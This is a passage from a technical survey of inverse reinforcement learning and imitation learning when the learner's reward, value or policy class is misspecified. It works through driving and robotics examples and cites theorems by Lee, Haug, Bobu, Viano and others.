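A low teaching risk can also result from the choice of units. If the designer multiplies the lane-change feature by 10, the passenger's weight on it falls from −0.6 to −0.06. Rescaling the weights to length 1 then gives a teaching risk of about 0.07 for a car without this feature, down from 0.6. The passenger and the car have not changed, and the diameter has grown to compensate. The risk therefore means little unless the diameter is reported with it.

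### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the loss

The bounds so far apply to learners that match feature expectations. In the five-cell row, no algorithm of any kind can guarantee a loss below 6.2 if the only feature it receives is the number of visits to the central cell. Consider a second expert with the opposite reward, 1 in the left-hand cell and −1 in the right-hand cell, who therefore follows the mirror-image policy. Both experts visit the central cell equally often, so the learner receives the same data from each. Any policy it chooses has opposite values under the two rewards, so its value is zero or less under at least one of them. Each expert earns 6.2, so the learner's loss under that reward is at least 6.2. An algorithm that goes left or right with equal probability achieves exactly this loss, which is half the worst loss from matching.

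At the junction, the same argument with a second passenger who prefers the inland road gives an unavoidable loss of 4.95, about half of 2ε_R/(1−γ). If a learner receives only feature expectations, a better algorithm can therefore reduce the worst-case loss by at most a factor of about two, and the loss still scales with 1/(1−γ).

A learner with more information might escape this limit. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, a September 2026 preprint, Lee, Kim and colleagues consider a learner that observes actual rewards. They study an offline contextual bandit, in which decisions have no effect on later states. The learner receives a fixed record of contexts, actions and noisy numerical rewards. For example, a taxi firm's log might record the weather as the context, the route as the action and the passenger's rating as the reward. A behaviour policy π_ref chose the logged actions. The learner's regret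 is its average shortfall in reward from the best action in each context.

A better algorithm can remove some of the loss in this setting. One of Lee and colleagues' examples can be adapted to a taxi firm. Ratings run from 0 to 1. Passengers rate every trip 0.75 higher on dry days, and they rate route A 0.125 higher than route B in any weather. Half the days are dry, but the firm used route A for only a quarter of its dry-day trips and for three quarters of its wet-day trips. Route A's average rating is therefore 0.31, against 0.56 for route B. The learner has two candidate reward functions, neither of which includes the weather. One has the correct difference between the routes, and the other uses these two misleading averages.

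The misleading candidate fits the individual ratings better, so with enough data, a learner that fits those ratings will very probably choose it and send every taxi down the worse route. A learner that instead fits differences between ratings given in the same weather cancels out the weather effect. It very probably picks the correct candidate, which gives it zero regret.

This remedy works because the missing part of the reward is the same for every action. For a residual that depends on the action, Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. It involves two quantities, and both are averages. The approximation error is

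ε = min over f in F of E[ (f(x, a) − r*(x, a))² ],

where F is a finite class of candidate reward functions, r* is the true reward, and the expectation is over logged contexts and actions. This is a mean squared error, so a large mistake about a rare action may hardly affect it. The coverage coefficient C describes how well the log covers the actions that might be best. For each context, take the actions that some candidate in F ranks highest, find the one that π_ref chooses least often, and take 1 divided by its probability. C is the average of this number over contexts. If π_ref takes such an action one time in ten in every context, C is 10.

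Let R_max be the top of the reward scale and N the number of logged observations. For any C ≥ 2, any ε up to R_max²/(32C) and any N ≥ C log₂|F|, there is a family of problems on which every learner has expected regret of at least

(1/48) · ( √(Cε) + R_max √(C log₂|F| / N) )

for some true reward in the family. With probability at least 1/8, the regret is at least half this amount. The learner may output any policy at all, including one that no candidate in F would recommend. It may even know the whole set-up in advance, apart from which reward is the true one.

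More data shrinks only the second term. To obtain the first, Lee and colleagues construct many contexts in which every candidate gives both actions the same value. The action that π_ref seldom takes is actually slightly better in some of these contexts and slightly worse in others, with no pattern. There are so many contexts that the log contains too few examples of the rare action in any one of them to tell whether it is better or worse there.

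However, the number of contexts in this construction grows with N, and Lee and colleagues call the result a finite-sample statement. It does not show that the loss would persist in a fixed environment as the log grew without limit. With a fixed, finite number of contexts, a learner could eventually ignore F and average the ratings for each action in each context.

For the misspecification term alone, the proof gives a lower bound of √(Cε)/(4√2), whose constant is larger than 1/48. With ratings from 0 to 1, C = 10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, regret of about 0.028 is unavoidable. The largest error at any single context and action in this construction is √(2Cε), or about 0.22. This worst-case error plays the role of ε_R, so the unavoidable regret is ε_R/8, while the derivation at the start of this section allows a loss of up to 2ε_R for a single decision. A better algorithm could therefore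 lower the constant, but no algorithm can make the worst-case loss shrink faster than in proportion to ε_R. Lee and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI to help write their proofs and that at least two of them verified each AI-generated proof.

### From logged rewards to demonstrations

Lee and colleagues' theorem does not transfer directly to inverse reinforcement learning. In their construction, π_ref chooses actions the same way whatever the true reward is, so the learner can learn about the reward only from the ratings. Demonstrations contain no ratings, but a competent expert's choices depend on R*. An optimal expert in the same construction would take the rare action in exactly those contexts where it is better, so a single demonstration in each context would identify the better action, which thousands of ratings could not do.

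The theorem does apply if the demonstrator's choices are unrelated to R*. Such demonstrations are equivalent to Lee and colleagues' log with the ratings removed, and a learner cannot do better with less information. But regret compares the learner with the best possible policy, while Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the learner matches the expert. A learner can match an expert who ignores R* by copying it, even if both do poorly under R*. The theorem also covers only single decisions, not how losses build up over a long drive.

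A learner that has access to the expert's actions, and not just to feature expectations, can avoid the loss altogether by copying them. Syed and Schapire (2010) analyse a learner that trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state and then follows its predictions. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the learner's value under the unknown true reward differs from the expert's by O(√ε). If the error rate is zero, there is no loss, whether or not any list of features can express the reward. At the junction, this learner would turn towards the coast, provided its classifier can distinguish the two roads.

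## What a learner infers when the true reward is not in its class

A missing feature lowers a learner's performance and changes the reward it infers. There may be no reward in the learner's class that fits the demonstrations, or all the rewards that fit may be wrong. The learner may also match all the expert behaviour it can observe and still perform badly. An example with four policies produces each of these results.

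### Four policies and a hidden hazard

A driver can take one of three routes or stay at home. The learner has features for progress (f₁) and comfort (f₂), but none for a level crossing without barriers, which the driver wants to avoid. The true weights on progress, comfort and the crossing are (1, 1, −5).

| Policy | Progress f₁ | Comfort f₂ | Hazard | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, the expert's route | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
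| D, a faster and smoother route over the crossing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| F, a route like E but over the crossing | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| S, staying at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Route E is the best of the four, and the expert always takes it.

Suppose first that the learner uses Syed and Schapire's class, in which the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Route D has one more unit each of progress and comfort than E, so D scores exactly 1 higher than E under every weighting in the class. No reward in the class makes E optimal, so the consistent set is empty.

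A learner that computes the consistent set would detect this, but the maximin game is solved without computing that set. The solution is D, which is 1 better than the expert under every reward in the class but 3 worse under the true reward. Under the true weights, which are not scaled to sum to 1, D gains 2 on the visible features and loses 5 at the crossing.

The certificate and the missed warning are the same number. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game is

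v* = min over w: max over π of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ],

which is the expert's smallest shortfall under any reward in the class. It is zero exactly when some reward makes the expert optimal. A positive v* can therefore mean that the expert drives badly or that the class lacks the expert's reward. Syed and Schapire's theorem assumes that the class is right, which leaves only bad driving as an explanation. That was the correct explanation for the demonstrator who tried to hit other cars, but it is the wrong one here.

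A learner that allows for imperfect experts is more likely to miss the warning. If it accepts any reward under which the expert falls short by at most t, the result depends entirely on whether t reaches 1. The expert's shortfall is 1 under every weighting, so the consistent set is empty for every t below 1 and contains the whole class at t = 1.

### When every consistent reward is wrong

Now let the weights take either sign. For E to be optimal, it must score at least as well as D and S:

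w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 (E against D)

2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 (E against S).

Route F adds no condition because it looks the same as E. Together, the two inequalities require w₂ ≤ 0, and if w₂ = 0, then w₁ = 0 too. So every consistent reward except the zero reward penalises comfort, which the driver values as much as progress.

The inference is sound given the reward class. The only visible differences between E and D are D's extra progress and comfort, so the expert must dislike at least one of them. The expert also prefers E to staying at home, which rules out a dislike of progress.

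A robust rule gives no protection here, because every nonzero reward in the set penalises comfort. Suppose the learner moves to a road without crossings and must choose between a comfortable route with totals (4, 6) and an uncomfortable one with totals (4, 0). Their true values are 10 and 4, but every nonzero consistent reward gives the uncomfortable route the higher value. The minimax-regret rule therefore selects the uncomfortable route, with a computed worst-case regret of zero and a true regret of 6.

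A demonstration on the new road could also expose the mistake. If the expert took the comfortable route there, the learner would have to conclude that w₂ ≥ 0, and only the zero reward would remain in the set. Further demonstrations on the old road, however many, would not remove any rewards from the set.

A learner that matches feature expectations cannot distinguish route F from route E, because their visible totals are identical. It may return F, which is worth 1, instead of E, which is worth 6, with a matching error of zero. The same can happen in the five-cell row of Haug and colleagues.

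### Haug's proposition and its smoothness condition

For one kind of problem, Haug and colleagues prove that a missing feature always makes the expert look suboptimal. Their Proposition 1 concerns a learner whose teaching risk is above zero, which means that some part of the true weight vector lies in directions the learner cannot register. A policy that is optimal for the true reward is then suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. (The zero reward is an exception.)

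The proof requires the set of feature expectations that policies can achieve to be the closure of a bounded open set with a smooth boundary, which means this set must be a solid body without edges or corners.

A ball lit from directly above shows why smoothness matters. Each point of the ball represents a policy, its height is the feature the learner lacks, and its shadow on the ground is what the learner sees. The best policy for a given reward is the surface point furthest in the direction of the reward's weights. If those weights have any vertical component, that point lies off the equator, and its shadow falls inside the edge of the ball's shadow. A point inside the edge is not the furthest in any horizontal direction, so no reward on the visible features makes the policy optimal.

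The margin can be tiny, however. On a ball of radius 1 with a teaching risk of 0.1, the truly optimal policy falls short by only 0.005 under the visible reward that suits it best. Haug and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a general upper limit on this smallest shortfall:

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the most that the learner's worldview matrix stretches any vector. For the ball, the limit is about 0.2. A learner that tolerates small mistakes by the expert will therefore often find a consistent reward even though a feature is missing.

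A finite MDP with two or more features never satisfies the smoothness condition exactly, because its achievable feature expectations form a polytope, and a corner of a polytope can be the furthest point in many directions. If the driver may also choose routes at random, the visible totals in the example fill a triangle with corners at S, D and E. Because E is a corner, it is optimal for every weight direction from (1, −1) to (1, −2), even though the teaching risk is 0.96. All these directions penalise comfort, so the signed class, which contains them, yields a wrong answer, and the nonnegative class yields an empty set.

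### What a Bayesian learner converges to

Bayesian learners usually assume a noisy expert, so they never reach an empty set. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing policy π is

P(π | w, β) = exp(β w·μ(π)) / Σ over π′ of exp(β w·μ(π′)),

where β measures how reliably the expert picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the optimum. Every policy has some probability under every reward, so no demonstration rules any reward out.

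With nonnegative weights (a, 1 − a), the probability of route E is

1 / ( 2 + e^β + e^(−β(2+2a)) ).

The 2 in the denominator comes from E and F, the next term from D and the last from S. This probability is highest at a = 1, where all the weight is on progress. If β = 1, each demonstration of E multiplies the odds of that reward over equal weights by about 1.0066. The odds are 2 to 1 after 100 demonstrations and about 750 to 1 after 1,000, so the learner becomes almost certain that comfort has no value.

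The evidence for this conclusion is that the expert never stays at home, which has little to do with comfort. Moving weight to progress fits that behaviour better because it makes staying at home less attractive, but it leaves the gap between D and E unchanged. The favoured reward still fits badly, because it predicts that the expert will take D on 57 per cent of trips when the expert never takes it.

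Statisticians have known the general pattern for decades. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near the candidate p that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution g of the data,

KL(g ‖ p) = Σ over x of g(x) log( g(x) / p(x) ).

Their theorem assumes independent observations, a prior that puts enough probability near the closest candidate, and a model that is not too complex. It also requires the smallest divergence to be finite. This last condition fails in the nonnegative class if the learner assumes perfectly optimal experts, because every candidate gives E a probability of zero. Adding noise to the behaviour model makes the divergence finite, but the learner then reaches a definite wrong answer instead of an empty set.

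Two or more candidates may also tie for closest. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that the posterior need not converge in that case. Suppose a driver always takes the emptier of two lanes, each lane is emptier half the time, and the learner cannot see the traffic. One candidate reward predicts the left lane with probability 3/4, and the other predicts the right lane with probability 3/4. Each choice triples the odds of the candidate that favors the chosen lane. After 100 choices, a split of 55 to 45 is unremarkable, but it gives odds of about 59,000 to 1. Over a long enough record, the learner will repeatedly switch from near certainty in one candidate to near certainty in the other.

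Some misspecification is harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian regression that assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right regression function when the errors are not normal. In that result, the class of functions contains the truth and only the noise model is wrong. When the reward class lacks a feature that the true reward depends on, the class itself excludes the truth, even if the noise model is right.

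*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the remedies statisticians have proposed. Under misspecification, the posterior's spread no longer matches how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, so a 95 per cent credible interval need not cover even the closest candidate 95 per cent of the time. A popular correction raises the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the posterior more diffuse. With a power of 0.1 in the driving example, 1,000 demonstrations count as 100, and the odds against equal weights fall from 750:1 to 2:1. This makes the learner more cautious, but with enough further demonstrations the posterior still concentrates on the same wrong reward.

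Other methods in Jewson's review replace the log-likelihood with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers, which can change the candidate the learner converges to. These methods suit data with a few odd observations, but in the driving example every demonstration is identical and optimal.

### Low inferred rationality as a warning

If a learner estimates β together with the weights, a low value may indicate that no candidate reward explains the behaviour well. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed this idea for physical corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm while it works. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table will push it straight down. A mostly sideways push may also lower the arm a little, but inefficiently, which suggests that the person wanted something else.

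The estimate of rationality comes from the wasted effort:

β̂ = k / ( 2( ‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ),

where u_H is the torque the person applied, u* is the smallest torque that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the action. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction concerned a known feature, and it reduces its learning step when that probability is low.

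The researchers recorded 12 people correcting a seven-joint robot arm that was carrying a cup, then varied which features the learner had. The estimated rationality was significantly higher when the learner had the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017).

A user study followed, also with 12 participants, who corrected either the cup's height above the table or its angle. Each participant worked with both a standard learner and the cautious one, without knowing how either worked. When the learner lacked the relevant feature, the cautious method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot, but no significant difference in whether it completed the task or understood what they wanted. The cautious method limits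 the damage from a correction the robot cannot interpret, but the robot does not learn the missing preference.

The test was also fairly easy. The researchers converted β̂ into a probability using recorded corrections that they had labelled themselves, and those recordings included table height and cup angle. A designer who does not know what is missing would not have such examples.

Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations in their 2020 paper. The learner had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. The weight vectors all had length 1, because doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table in four scenarios:

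- When people avoided the laptop, which the learner had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. Two careless demonstrations lowered the combined estimate of β to about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration.
- When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the learner had no feature, it spread its belief over all the weights and favoured the lowest values of β.
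- With the person in a different position and the arm's start and end points unchanged, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. A demonstration of this kind could give high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.
- When people kept the cup near the table, a known feature, most lowered it gradually, although the model's optimum was to lower it at once. Single demonstrations gave no clear answer, but all 12 together identified the right weights.

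The body-avoiding paths that missed the laptop correspond to the wrong consistent set in the driving example, because in both cases the learner attributes the effect of a hidden feature to a visible one. Other people in the same scenario took paths that ignored the laptop, and when the learner used all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was lower than in the laptop scenario. Bobu and colleagues therefore recommend varied data, which a single wrong reward is less likely to explain.

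The four driving policies also show how much this kind of detection depends on the class. With nonnegative weights, the best fit to an expert who always takes E puts all the weight on progress and gives β = 0.28. This fit gives E a probability of 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of a random choice, which is a clear warning. Signed weights remove the warning, because weights in the direction (2, −3) score E and F above both D and S. The fit then keeps improving as β grows, and the learner has the greatest possible confidence in a reward that penalises comfort. Bobu and colleagues allowed only nonnegative weights on their three costs in the demonstration experiments, which helps detection.

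### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low β can also come from a noisy demonstrator whose reward is in the class. For example, a second driver might care only about progress but choose carelessly, with β = 0.28. This driver takes D 36 per cent of the time, E and F 27 per cent each, and stays at home 9 per cent of the time. Given enough trips, the learner estimates the same weights and the same β for this driver as for the careful expert who avoids the crossing.

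The careless driver varies routes, while the careful expert always takes E. The estimate does not reflect this difference because, in a Boltzmann model with a linear reward, the likelihood depends on the demonstrations only through their number and their feature totals. A designer could see the difference by comparing the predicted and observed frequencies of each route, which would match well for the careless driver and poorly for the careful expert. The designer could not make this comparison after a single demonstration of E.

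Even a poor fit does not show that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a faulty reward class from a faulty model of human behaviour. A driver who likes progress and comfort equally, doesn't care about crossings, and doesn't know that routes D and F exist would also take E every time. The learner would get the same data from this driver as from the careful expert, although this driver's reward is in the learner's class.

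Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of mistake about a person's options. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one, and a robot infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The researchers point out that the mistake is easy to detect if the person chooses something the robot thought impossible, so they focus on cases where the person chooses an option the robot thought was available.

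Their experiments used simulated people in small grid worlds, and the robot's reward class always contained the true reward. The median loss from assuming the wrong options was zero for every type of mistake they tested. The worst results came when the person lacked the best option and had some options that the robot did not consider. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest 24.7, compared with 0.23 and 1.6 when the robot considered everything the person could do. In one of the bad cases, the simulated person chose the less harmful of two poor paths through lava. The only alternatives the robot considered were shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava.

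Recent work uses detection to decide what to ask next. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality value, and a value near zero means the demonstrator paid too little attention to that feature. The robot explains which features are unclear and requests demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar detection to correct the robot's beliefs and choose which preferences to ask about. Both methods start with a fixed list of candidate features, so neither could identify the level crossing. They might still reveal a problem in the signed class. The answer to a question that isolated comfort would show that the driver likes it, which contradicts every nonzero reward that fits the original demonstrations.

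In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that the record is incomplete. A doctor in intensive care, for instance, may act on something visible at the bedside that nobody wrote down, so a reward inferred from the written record could be misleading. Their algorithm quantifies how much information the record might be missing, and they test it on simulated navigation, a cancer-treatment simulator and intensive care data. Because the algorithm measures only how much could be missing, a large value is a reason to investigate the record but does not prove that the doctor saw something more.

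## Whether the reward, the value function or the policy must be representable

A learner that copies the expert's actions doesn't need a realizable reward, but it must assume a realizable policy. Viano and colleagues compare assumptions about the reward, the expert's value function and the expert's policy, and work out how much data a learner needs under each.

### Three classes that may contain the truth

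Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, H, without discounting. The expert's value function Q_E(s, a) at a given step is the expected total reward from then on if the driver takes action a in state s and the expert does all the driving afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q_E(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V_E(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and V_E(s′) is the total reward the expert can expect from there.

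- **Reward realizability:** the learner's class of reward functions contains the true reward.
- **Expert-value realizability:** the learner's class of value functions contains Q_E.
- **Policy realizability:** the learner's class of policies contains π_E.

The value function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a driver might choose between two equally good lanes according to the song on the radio. A policy class contains this driver only if its policies can depend on the song, but the value function is the same for both lanes and need not depend on it. Viano and colleagues prove a similar result for problems whose observations include a lot of irrelevant noise. A policy class that contains every expert in their family of problems must be exponentially large, but a single two-dimensional class of value functions is enough for all of them.

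In another respect, specifying the value function takes more information than specifying the reward. The second term of the Bellman equation depends on where each action leads and on what the expert does next, so someone who knows the reward exactly may still not know Q_E.

An offline learner receives only recordings of the expert. An interactive learner acts in the environment itself and can query the expert's action in any state it reaches. Neither observes rewards, and both aim to reduce the performance gap J(π_E) − J(π) to ε.

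### A known reward on unknown roads

Suppose the reward class contains only the true reward, so the learner knows what the driver wants. Viano and colleagues prove that an interactive learner may still need Ω(X/ε) rounds (at least a constant times X/ε), where the number of states is proportional to X. In each round the learner makes one drive and may consult the expert at every step. The proof uses a family of problems that share the same reward and have only two steps, random starting states and deterministic transitions. For any learner, at least one of these problems requires this many rounds.

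This is difficult because the reward specifies which places are worth reaching but not which actions lead there. Suppose a car starts either in a town or at one of X country junctions, turns left or right, and arrives at the coast (worth 1) or a quarry (worth 0). Both turns from the town lead to the coast, but only one turn from each junction does, and nothing at the junction indicates which. A drive starts in the country with probability 4ε, with each junction equally likely.

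After n drives, the learner has never visited a fraction of about e^(−4εn/X) of the junctions, and it can only guess there. Its expected loss is therefore about

4ε · ½ · e^(−4εn/X),

which falls to ε after X·ln 2/(4ε) drives. With 1,000 junctions and ε = 0.01, that is about 17,300 drives. Consulting the expert does not shorten the process, because an answer reveals the correct turn at one junction only, and the learner could have found that out by trying a turn.

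### Why apprenticeship learning escapes this bound

Abbeel and Ng's bound does not grow with the number of states, but it does not contradict this result because their learner knows the dynamics or has a simulator. A learner with a map of the junctions could plan a route to the coast from each of them without demonstrations.

Viano and colleagues make the same exception for language models. When a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the state is the text so far and the next state is that text plus the new token. These dynamics are completely known, so the lower bound does not apply.

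A learner without a map can make one by exploring, and it then needs few demonstrations. But exploring takes about as many drives as the learner would otherwise have needed expert queries. A corollary of the theorem is that at least one of the two numbers, drives or expert queries, must be of order X/ε. Apprenticeship guarantees therefore assume both a realizable reward and dynamics that the learner already knows or has enough drives to learn.

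### What the expert's value function adds

If the learner's class contains Q_E and the learner can consult the expert, the number of states drops out of the bound. Viano and colleagues prove this for an algorithm they call OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning). It starts from an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ over steps of E[ Q_E(s, π_E) − Q_E(s, π) ].

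Here Q_E(s, π) is the average of Q_E over the actions π might take in s, and the expectation is over the states the learner reaches. Each term is the loss from letting the learner choose one action before the expert takes over.

The learner doesn't know Q_E, so it replaces each term with the largest value that any function in its class would give. Syed and Schapire do the same with rewards by taking the worst case over the reward weights. In both methods, the result bounds the true loss only if the class contains the true function.

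OVI learns the policy for one step of the drive at a time:

1. Drive with the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert what to do in the states reached.
2. Starting from a policy that picks actions at random, find the value function in the class under which the expert's answers beat the current policy by the most.
3. Make the actions that this function scores highly more probable, and return to step 2.
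4. After K repetitions, average the K policies.

Because the earlier policies are already fixed, the distribution of states does not change while the learner works on the current step. The number of expert queries is at most of order

H⁵ Q_max⁴ log(A) log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴,

up to further logarithmic factors. Q_max is the largest possible total reward, A the number of actions, |Q| the number of candidate value functions and δ the probability of failure. A variant needs only about 1/ε² queries, although the number of drives still grows as 1/ε⁴.

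The country junctions are still hard. Each junction has two possible correct turns, so a class that covers every possible road network needs 2^X value functions. The logarithm of the class's size is proportional to X, so the bound again depends on the number of junctions. A small class of value functions can contain Q_E only if the designer already knows a lot about where the turns lead.

### Learning from recordings alone

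Viano and colleagues also prove that the interaction is necessary. They construct two-step problems in which a class of two value functions always contains Q_E, yet every offline learner needs Ω(X/ε) recorded trajectories. OVI solves the same problems by querying the expert once, in a state the expert never visits.

Many offline methods do even worse, because they choose actions only by the scores that candidate value functions assign. Suppose the expert always turns left at the start, onto a road where every action earns 1. Turning right leads to a ferry terminal with two ferries, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The expert knows which ferry to take, so both turns are worth 1. Two candidate value functions differ only in which ferry is the good one, and the recordings never show the terminal.

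The two turns score the same under both candidates, so a learner that relies on scores has to treat them alike. Half its drives reach the terminal, and for one of the two possible answers it picks the wrong ferry at least half the time. Its expected loss is therefore at least 1/4, however many recordings it has. A learner that copied the expert would turn left and have zero loss. Viano and colleagues prove the same limit with an example that also has three states, two problems and two value functions.

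The obstacle disappears if the expert's driving covers enough of the states, but Viano and colleagues do not think this is easy to achieve in practice. Their results for tasks with more than one step and unknown dynamics are as follows.

| The learner's class contains | Recordings only | Expert queries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| the true reward | not enough | not enough |
| the expert's value function | not enough | enough (OVI) |
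| the expert's policy | enough (behaviour cloning) | enough (DAgger) |

"Enough" means that the amount of data can be polynomial in H, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the logarithm of the class size (and, for OVI, log A). Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions, while DAgger fits one to the actions the expert gives when asked about states the learner reaches.

### Smaller networks in four control tasks

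To test whether these differences matter in practice, Viano and colleagues trained experts by reinforcement learning in four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and interactive methods received 10 rounds of expert labels. They repeated every experiment with 50 random seeds.

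With networks of width 64, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks, but their performance fell as the networks shrank. OVI did best across all sizes and still performed well at the smallest. SPOIL, an offline value-based method, generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on the pole task and a two-link swinging arm. These results fit the theory, in which OVI's advantage comes from combining value functions with expert queries.

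However, width is only a proxy for what a network can represent. A network with two neurons per layer may produce a good policy even if it cannot represent the expert's value function. The experiments also used a simplified OVI that learns one policy for all steps, whereas the theorem covers the version that learns a separate policy for each step.

In a separate synthetic problem whose value class contained Q_E, OVI's loss fell much faster than DAgger's. DAgger's trajectories moved closer to the expert's, while OVI's stayed as far away as before. The problem has exponentially many optimal policies, and DAgger uses its data to identify the one the expert uses.

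### When one decision is the whole task

If H = 1, nothing follows the first action, so the expert's value function is the reward. Reward realizability is then sufficient even for an offline learner. Viano and colleagues credit this result to Joshi, Li and colleagues' *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2026).

Typically, the context is a question, the action is a complete answer, and the expert demonstrates one of many correct answers. A policy class has to capture which correct answer the expert tends to give, while a reward class only has to capture which answers are correct. Joshi and colleagues show that, for an optimal expert, a designer can turn any policy class that contains the expert into a suitable reward class that is no larger. Each policy becomes a reward that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to all others. There is no corresponding way to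 turn any suitable reward class into a policy class that contains the expert and is no larger.

The learner still can't pick just any reward that fits the demonstrations, because a reward that counts every answer as correct fits them all, much as the zero reward belongs to the consistent set. Joshi and colleagues instead keep a weight on every candidate reward. Their procedure has to enumerate the reward class and search over all possible answers, which is infeasible for long answers written token by token.

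OVI can break that search into one small choice per token, but the learner's class must then contain the expert's value function at every token, not just the reward for the final answer. The learner must also be able to query the expert.

### When the learner cannot act as the expert does

Human drivers understand a police officer's hand signals, and a self-driving car may not. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give this as a case in which the learner's policy class does not contain π_E. They drop policy realizability but keep reward realizability: the true reward is unknown, but they assume that it belongs to a class R. The learner plays the game

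minimise over π in Π: max over r in R of [ J(π_E; r) − J(π; r) ].

Since R contains the true reward, the worst shortfall over R is still an upper bound on the true shortfall. But the learner may now be unable to reduce that worst shortfall to zero. Syed and Schapire's argument that the learner can always do at least as well as the expert requires an optimal policy to be available to the learner for every choice of weights, and Π may not contain one.

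For known dynamics, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues bound the loss of an algorithm that selects the policy in Π whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's. With rewards between 0 and 1 and N expert samples, the loss is at most

(3/(1−γ)) · min over π in Π of ‖d_π − d_E‖₁ + a term that shrinks as 1/√N,

where d_π and d_E are the occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1. The first term plays the same part as 2ε_R/(1−γ) does for a missing reward feature, since no amount of data reduces it. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, it allows a loss of 3 out of a possible 100. The comparison of occupancy measures covers every bounded reward, so this bound would hold without a reward class. The reward class matters for the game.

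That algorithm shows what is statistically possible. Practical methods often reduce exploration by starting the learner's practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations. This can fail when the learner is less capable than the expert. For example, a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but still be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to also start practice runs from states that good policies within Π can reach. They found the same benefit in continuous control and locomotion tasks, where the additional states came from previously recorded, non-expert data.

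### Language-model students that cannot imitate their teachers

Training a small language model on the output of a larger one raises the same problem. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation. In supervised fine-tuning the student trains on recorded expert answers, while in on-policy distillation it generates its own answers and the expert supplies the probability it would have given each one.

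The expert was first trained from the student's own starting model with reinforcement learning, to make sure that the student could represent it. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning matched this expert, and distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning fell well short when the demonstrations came from a source the student could not represent, such as a much larger model that scored above 95 per cent on one of the tasks.

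They prove that this gap can arise even in one-step problems where the expert is perfect and the student's class Π contains a perfect policy π*. In their construction, the expert nearly always gives a correct answer that no policy in Π can produce. The correct answer within the student's reach appears in only one demonstration in C. For N demonstrations, the expected loss of any offline learner is at least of order

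min{ 1, C log|Π| / N }.

If C is 1,000, the student needs thousands of demonstrations to see a handful it can use. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' positive result for one-step problems, because their learner may give any answer, including the expert's usual one, whereas this student has to choose a policy from Π.

Zhang and colleagues do not assume a reward class. What they require in its place is a relation between the expert's preferences and the reward. They write the expert's signal, for instance the log-probability it gives to answer y to prompt x, as

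f(π_E(y | x)) = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x),

where h collects the preferences that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a student policy comes within η of the highest average signal available in Π, and let δ be the most by which h can favour any such policy over π*. The student's reward then falls short of that of π* by at most (η + δ)/α. A strong preference of the expert's is harmless if the student cannot act on it, just as a missing weather feature is harmless to a car that cannot change the weather.

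In their two-dimensional example, the expert's answers are normally distributed around (−2, 2) with unit variance, and an answer earns 1 if its second coordinate is positive. A student that can move its average only up or down settles at (0, 2) and earns 0.977. A student whose two coordinates must be equal settles at (0, 0) and earns 0.5. Neither student can represent the expert, but only the second must give up reward to resemble it more closely.

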